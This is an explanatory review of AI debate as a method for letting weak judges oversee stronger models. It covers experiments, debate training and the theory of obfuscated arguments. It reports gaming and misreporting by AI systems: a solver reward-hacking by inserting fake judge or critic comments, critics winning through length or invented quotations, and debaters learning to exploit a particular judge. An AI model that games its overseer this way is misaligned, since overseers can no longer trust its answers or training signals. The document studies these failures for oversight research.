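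Farquhar and Shah list debate among the team's projects aimed at much more capable systems, and concede that this focus has probably made them late to some useful work on current systems. They expect safety to depend heavily on control in the near future. The company's June 2026 roadmap for limiting harm from its own AI agents is a further sign that it is preparing for alignment to fall short, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. Farquhar and Shah still intend to keep investing in amplified oversight, because alignment is the only approach they know of that might work for very powerful systems.

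Shah and Farquhar state the aim of amplified oversight more loosely than the 2025 plan did. They want weak overseers to be able to give strong AI systems good incentives during training, and they no longer mention a judge who understands every reason and can reflect forever. This may just be a shorter wording, since they still direct readers to the plan for their overall approach.

Their published work on the subject includes prover-estimator debate, which they say makes progress on obfuscated arguments, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. In the study, evidence found by an AI system helped the raters a lot. When they also saw details such as the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, which made them less accurate overall. The experiment did not use debate, but it supports the concern in the plan that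 a judge given more explanation can make worse decisions.

The team has also worked on myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that depends less on the judge's ability to spot cheating. MONA removes the incentive for a model to cheat through a multi-step plan, even when an overseer would not notice the plan. The overseer can still reward steps that look likely to be useful later. Amplified oversight is instead meant to help the overseer understand what the model is doing.

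Most of the effort in amplified oversight, especially recently, has gone into experiments with different forms of debate. Shah and Farquhar had not published these experiments as of July 2026.

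## Does debate help a weaker judge in experiments?

Debate has made weaker judges more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others, depending on the task, the judge, and whether researchers trained the debaters or only prompted them. Google DeepMind has published two of the main studies. In the first, from 2024, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not clearly beat letting the judge answer alone. In the second, from August 2026, the researchers trained the debaters and got more encouraging results.

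Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which researchers call information asymmetry. Parrish and colleagues tried this setup in 2022 with people as debaters and judges, and one or two turns of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues got good results from language models in 2024, and more persuasive debaters made their judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by roughly 4%.

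### Google DeepMind's 2024 study

Hiding a story from the judge doesn't closely reproduce the problem debate is meant to solve, because a person overseeing a very capable AI system might have all the same documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on tasks where the judge was less capable than the debaters, as well as on tasks where it had less information. All eleven authors, including Brown-Cohen, Albanie and Shah, worked at Google DeepMind.

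The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets and reduced every question to a choice between a right answer and a wrong one.

- Three tasks hid a text from the judge. They used QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and expert explanations of very hard science questions.
- Five tasks gave the judge and the debaters the same information. They covered school and college subjects, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the hard science questions without the explanations.
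- One task used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

The study compared six protocols.

| Protocol | How the judge reaches an answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Sees the question and the two answers, with no help |
| Direct answering with the text | Also reads the text that the other protocols hide |
| Consultancy | Questions one AI, which must defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time |
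| Open consultancy | Questions one AI, which defends the answer it would give itself |
| Debate | Reads three rounds between two AIs with opposite assigned answers |
| Open debate | Reads a debate in which one AI defends the answer it would give itself and the other opposes it |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a strong model, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

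Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easier to beat than direct answering, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. Kenton and colleagues chose this design to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, same information |
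|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

A p-value of 0.037 means that a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. They considered the two middle rows the most informative about oversight, and in those rows debate helped slightly or not at all. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11). When there was a hidden text, every judge did best by reading it.

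The open protocols are closer to how a developer would use debate in training, because the model defends the answer it chose. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so training on its verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

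Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. On the tasks with shared information, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be 84% accurate but would catch none of its errors.

Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help. Kenton and colleagues considered both results mildly bad signs for training, which is supposed to teach debaters to give better speeches and use later rounds better. They also rated five debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but only slightly, and mostly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

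The researchers then read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. Better debaters would not have prevented those errors. The other 12 debates, about common misconceptions, failed for more varied reasons, and in six of them the question was ambiguous.

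Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic because they had only prompted the models to debate, rather than training them to. Their debaters had also been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side, and their judges had probably been trained much more on answering questions than on judging arguments. They said the most immediate next step was to train the debaters. Google DeepMind published that experiment two years later, after several smaller groups had tested debate on newer models.

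### Debaters that choose their own answers

In February 2026, Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako, who work at Palaestra Research rather than Google DeepMind or AISI, published mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. The debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. The judge could accept both solutions or reject both.

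Researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which varied the task, the models, the number of solutions and whether debaters could choose the best of four speeches. Debate was worse in 11 conditions, tied in four and better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any speeches worked at least as well as debate.

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini debaters, the judge rejected the wrong solutions 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. This is a serious failure for an oversight method, because a judge is most needed when the AI systems are wrong.

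Unlike in the 2018 proposal, both debaters in this game could win, so neither had much reason to attack the other's solution. Elasky and Nakasako later dropped the two-solution format for this reason.

The one hopeful result came from the ARC-AGI puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini solution and a critic. Choosing the best of four speeches raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Training might therefore help debate more than consultancy, but choosing among four speeches is only a rough substitute for training.

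In May 2026 the same two researchers and Naman Goyal reported more positive results with stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model proposed a solution, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, which is harder to beat than a consultant forced to defend wrong answers. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI.

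Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last column below gives ordinary accuracy, which they added in June.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
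| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |

The 14-point gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable.

In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues argue that this requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often checked solutions itself when there was no critic, but with a critic it usually just summarised the arguments. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the rule.

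Later rounds again did not help the judges, who did just as well after reading only the solution and the critic's first statement. A developer who wants a single verdict could therefore skip the rest of the debate.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, added 2,204 judged competition mathematics problems across three pairings. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate seemed to help this judge because it was compared with consultancy, which had lowered the judge's score.

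Commenting on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate just because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues responded with the accuracy figures in the table, which still show gains. The same commenter thought the protocol was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debate, since the critic may agree with the solution. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. Their results are good evidence for adding an independent critic, but weaker evidence for the competitive game proposed in 2018.

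The update also casts doubt on how carefully the judges checked. On programming problems, the judge from the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often just following the critic, which would make its verdicts only as trustworthy as the critic.

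### Debaters trained to win

The studies so far mostly tested whether hearing a debate improves a judge's verdict. For training, it matters more whether a model rewarded for winning debates gives better answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) approximated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and picking those the judge scored highest. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote AISI's safety case sketch, worked on the project.

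Most of its main results come from 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and ARC-AGI puzzles. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results.

When the researchers selected programming solutions only for the judge's approval, the approval rate rose but the share of correct solutions fell, because the selection favored wrong solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic prevented this. Allowing a reply to the critic improved results further on programming and puzzles but made them worse on formal proofs.

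Selecting the most persuasive criticisms added no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. This is a problem for debate as a training method, because the 2018 proposal relies on both sides improving together. Arcadia Alignment did not conclude that training the critic is useless. The experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit, and a trained critic may matter only when the proposer has learned to get past an untrained one.

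In an August 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind trained both sides of a debate with reinforcement learning (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate by voting eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, because real oversight would have to work without them.

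For comparison, they trained a solver whose answers went straight to the judge. This solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, a failure called reward hacking. It learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete. Over the same run, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

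Debate training largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% on problems kept out of training, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed close to the peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training directly on correct answers, which reached 77.3%. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues regard the stability as more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so doesn't know when to stop training.

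The debate runs used a learning rate one quarter that of the comparison runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in reward hacking. It less obviously explains the higher peak.

The researchers also tried critics that did not learn during training. These preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic, so the researchers called it essential to train both the solver and the critic. Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable benefit from improving the critic. The two results may be compatible, since a solver has far more opportunity to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses over a long training run than in a selection among 50 answers.

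In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, debate helped more if the solver could answer the critic. With this extra turn, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been under the normal judge. This differs from the 2024 result, where more rounds made no difference, and supports the earlier suggestion that later turns might become useful with training.

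The solver also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to override than a harmful goal the model has learned.

The critic behaved less well, and in early runs with no length limit it won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge tended to find convincing. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Even with a limit, the critic often invented quotations when it faced the weakened judge. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

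They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. As in the 2024 logic puzzles, a model that knew where the error was could not always convince the judge.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar training experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solver in that study became more accurate, while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and points out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training.

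*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, which returns to the 2018 image game, also suggests that debate's main benefit may be to protect the judge. The judge became less accurate as a lone consultant grew more capable, but its accuracy held steady under debate. However, debate barely beat the combined verdicts of several runs of the judge on random parts of the image.

### People as judges

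None of these training experiments used human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent comparison of people and models. Its authors work at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe, not at Google DeepMind or AISI. They collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from eight language models.

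The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each subject, each with one true and one false statement. A participant chose one statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

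The table compares people with models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
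| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who questioned a consultant did not improve. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain for people is encouraging but less secure than its size suggests. They made 38 correct choices out of 92 (41.3%) before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with so few people, 57.6% is not clearly above it. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

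Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion within a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The voting figures come from a new analysis of the same participants, so they do not independently confirm the main result.

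### Why people and models may differ

The models in this study could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate. GPT-5.2 gained much less from the debate than people did, but it was still far more accurate than they were afterward. Someone who has never heard of mirror life can learn a lot from a debate, but a model that starts at 92% accuracy has little room to improve and can still be persuaded to give up a correct answer.

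Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold true or false beliefs. This brought the models' starting accuracy close to 50%, but the results still varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. However, a model told to believe something false may keep defending it because it is following instructions, whereas a person with a false belief may be glad to learn the truth.

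Model judges may also make the same mistakes as the debaters. In the Palaestra studies, the judge and debaters always came from the same company, and in several cases from the same family of models. A human judge might notice an error that the models miss, or fail to follow an argument that they follow easily.

Training could widen the difference, because debaters learn the weaknesses of their particular judge. An answer that pretends to contain the judge's own comments would probably not fool a person, but a person might respond to flattery or confidence. Human biases are a separate gap in the case for debate. The experiments with model judges therefore show that a trained debater can find a judge's weaknesses, but not which weaknesses it would find in people.

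### Why suitable tasks are hard to choose

A good test needs questions that the debaters can answer better than the judge and whose correct answers the researchers know. Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to give the debaters this advantage, but the experiment may then mainly test whether they can find the right quotation. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan's QuALITY experiments did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

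Tasks based on ability can become too easy within months. Elasky and colleagues rejected several sets of logic and programming problems because their models already solved nearly all of them. Researchers can handicap the models, as Wells and colleagues did by shortening the solver's reasoning, but this makes the experiment less like the situation it is meant to represent.

Harder problems often have unreliable answer keys. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming problems, and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the set raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than debate added in any of their later comparisons. Errors in the answer key can therefore hide the effect of debate or create a false one. The debates helped expose some of these errors, because the models' disagreements often pointed to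 an unclear instruction.

Even a reliable answer key can make a task less suitable for testing debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues scored only the final answer to each mathematics problem. A solution with a mistake in the middle can still end with the right number, so a judge who sees the mistake may have to solve the whole problem to know which debater should win. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one small step.

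The tasks that most need better oversight, such as planning research or weighing conflicting values, usually have no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in these tasks than in mathematics, and they call such tasks an important direction for their next experiments.

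## What has been proved about debate, and under which assumptions?

Theorems are the main reason to expect debate to favour true answers on tasks with no answer key. The 2018 theorem assumed unlimited computing power and a faultless judge. Since 2023, theorists have been replacing these assumptions with more realistic ones, but each replacement has added a new condition or narrowed the range of questions the theorem covers.

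### An honest debater with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the 2018 theory allows a protocol in which the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution to a problem, which no language model can do. A liar with ordinary resources might then beat an honest debater with the same resources, and training would reward the liar.

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater and the judge must both run efficiently. The honest debater may use only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, and must still be more likely to win even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

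Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Both the judge and the debaters can consult it. The debaters' access represents their ability to predict what people would say. In the theorem, only the judge's consultations count, because only those take up anyone's time.

The black box matters because complexity theory already has powerful methods for checking the work of a single strong prover. Those methods need the exact code of the checking procedure, and nobody has code for human judgement. The main theorems behind those methods are false when the computation includes a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have two provers compete, which recovers much of the lost checking power.

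Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is right, Alice wins.

If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T. For a million-step problem, the log T factor is about 20. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. A liar can still hide a false step in a very long argument, but Bob can find it by checking the argument line by line, which takes him about as much work as it took Alice to write it.

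People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats each judgement as a poll. In the paper's example, a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. When Alice leaves one out, she has to estimate what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say three quarters. Bob can accept the estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate.

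Small polling errors can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if every poll is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. An average over a large group meets this condition easily. But if the final answer depended on whether an odd number of people said yes, one changed vote would reverse it, and K would be very large.

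The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², which is less than the length of the argument only if K is small. Even then, a constant number of answers can be large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, so the theorem does not estimate how many answers a real debate would need.

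Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended both versions to cases where the model must also devise the solution. The model might write its own plan for the caffeine review, justify the plan and then carry it out, and Bob could object to any step. After training, developers would keep running the debate, but without human judges, and would trust Alice's answer unless Bob found a flaw.

This work removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, and it allows for disagreement among people. It still assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately and that the human answers are correct. It also adds the requirement that someone could in principle check the whole argument by reading it. This requirement limits debate to roughly the class of problems called MA, the same limit that Barnes and Christiano had expected obfuscated arguments to impose.

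### Assigning probabilities to subclaims

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. For a large change to a program, Alice would need documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 game avoided this work by expanding one branch of the argument at a time, but that left it vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in June 2025. It keeps the branches but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The steps below follow the corrected version of July 2026.

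1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to examine next, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
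5. When they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge, the judge decides whether it is true.

Alice first receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer. After that, she earns money by catching Bob in an error. Each round produces an outcome of 1 for true or 0 for false. In the last round the outcome is the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds it comes from drawing truth values for the subclaims from Bob's own probabilities and working out whether the main claim would then be true. If p is the probability Bob gave earlier, Alice's payoff is

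stake × direction × (outcome − p)

where direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake is 1 in the last round and smaller in every earlier one, so a lie that saves Bob a little at the start can cost him more at the end.

In the earlier example of 100 subclaims, this removes the reward for hiding a flaw. Alice's claim is false because one subclaim is false, and neither debater can tell which one, but Bob no longer has to pick one to attack. He can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, which is consistent because he expects one of the 100 to be false.

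Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether 99% is too high or too low. Because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can do no better than pick at random.

| What Alice says about 99% | Payoff if the subclaim is true (99 in 100) | Payoff if it is false (1 in 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero. She therefore earns nothing on average by obfuscating, whereas a correct answer would have earned her the opening reward. If she knew which subclaim was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and win 0.99, but the judge would then see the flaw in her argument.

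### When an argument is stable

The same estimates cause trouble when Alice is honest. Suppose her main claim and all 100 subclaims are true, and she knows it. Bob can still say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. Alice picks any subclaim, says "too low" and wins 0.01. If the opening reward for a correct answer is more than 0.01, Bob does better by lying. He loses little because he can spread the lie about the main claim over many subclaims, so that each estimate is only slightly wrong.

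The stability condition limits how thinly he can spread his doubt. Suppose the correct answer to each subclaim is replaced by a wrong one with probability at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε. If ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

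A count of scientific studies can satisfy this condition or badly fail it. The table compares the argument from 100 subclaims with two such counts, on the assumption that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it.

| Argument | Subclaims that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
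| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All of 100 subclaims must be true | 1 | 100 | 100% |

In the first row, Bob can reject the conclusion only by doubting at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies. However he spreads those doubts, he must give some study at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of being wrong. If Alice knows that study is sound, she picks it and wins at least 0.26.

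The stakes depend on ρ. With one layer of subclaims and ρ set to 4, the opening reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob would lose 0.26 by lying and 0.06 by telling the truth, so he does better by telling the truth. In the argument from 100 subclaims, he would lose only 0.01 by lying, so he does better by lying. The developers could set ρ to 100 instead, but the opening reward would then be 1/10,000, which would be very hard to detect among the random gains and losses of training.

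### What the theorem guarantees

For an argument with d layers of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts.

- **If Alice is honest:** when she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **If Alice is sometimes wrong:** some strategy for Bob holds her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He doesn't need much more computing power than she has.

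The second part doesn't depend on stability. An honest Alice may lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability cannot help a dishonest Alice win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject some true claims rather than accept false ones, because their protocol can't distinguish the two when the argument is unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and training should teach her to use it.

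Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly in any Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning one where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then makes his best response. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice to get close to such an equilibrium in training.

The theorem's conditions have to hold on nearly every question. With three layers and a ρ of 4, for example, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 90% of the time only if each condition fails on at most one question in 12,800. Debate might work well with far more exceptions, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

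The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeated correction. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If Alice has a way to tell his estimates from the truth on average, he adjusts them until that method stops working, then deals with the next one. The proof shows that the corrections end after a limited number of steps. But each correction depends on knowing the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure. The theorem establishes that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

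Bob's size also depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims in each layer, because the bound contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for 100. The single hidden flaw among 100 subclaims is an easy case, since Bob only has to give every subclaim the same probability. In general, though, Alice must divide her argument into small groups of subclaims. Small groups can be stable. For example, if three witnesses agree and the majority decides, two of them have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 1.5.

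Prover-estimator debate removes the need to write out the whole argument and the need for the honest side to locate the flaw, but it still assumes that human judgement is right on the final subclaim. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the work, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory treats the two as the same model or similar ones, and that it would fail if the prover were much stronger.

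The main theorem as first published was wrong, and the error went uncorrected for about a year. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of one subclaim given the truth of others, while the corrected definition uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and repaired the proof in the revision of 23 July 2026. The basic idea survived, but the error is a reason for caution about new theorems in this area, even those by experts.

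### Barnes's response

Beth Barnes commented under the 2025 post that the technical work had really impressed her. She considered it a big accomplishment to state the problem precisely enough to prove something meaningful about it. But she did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate and similar methods. She also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the next version. The July 2026 revision still has that title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

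Irving agreed with her comment. He wanted more experiments with people and more sets of test questions designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, so researchers had not studied it in enough detail.

Jacob Pfau questioned her conclusion. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the guarantee that an honest debater can win with a true claim. He thought that most people who knew about the problem did not know this and should learn a lot from the paper. He also wondered whether her concern was that the proof showed only that a suitable Bob exists.

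Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. Anyone can stop liars from winning with them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in their original post.

Her objection fits the mathematics. In the example of 100 subclaims, the protocol stops the liar from gaining from the lie, but an honest debater whose claim depends on 100 true subclaims can also lose. This is still an improvement for safety, because training no longer rewards the lie. But debate is unreliable for a class of true answers that may be large.

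Barnes thought the stability condition was quite strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but acknowledged that a judge would need some reason to believe the evidence was independent.

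She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. Mathematicians often understand a proof this well, but nobody has that understanding of a list of possible factors of an enormous number.

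Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a proof from a textbook and argue about whether it used a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. The debaters would have to rely on a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

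*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues including Chen and Brown-Cohen (2026), gives a new protocol for the same class of stable arguments, without the probability estimates. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he chooses a subclaim, and they continue with it until the judge can decide.

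Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 statements must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one, without knowing anything about the studies. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support the drug, Bob can win by pointing out that a single false statement could change the conclusion.

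For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates how often to pick each subclaim by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The calculation uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, which is the ρ in the stability condition. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of following the error down each layer, so he has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of exposing it after d layers.

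With three layers and a ρ of 4, a lie therefore survives at most 63 debates in 64. Running about 190 debates on the same question would give a 95% chance of exposing it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean looking at 970,299 items. Bob can do better than random choice if he recognises a false subclaim, since he can then choose it directly.

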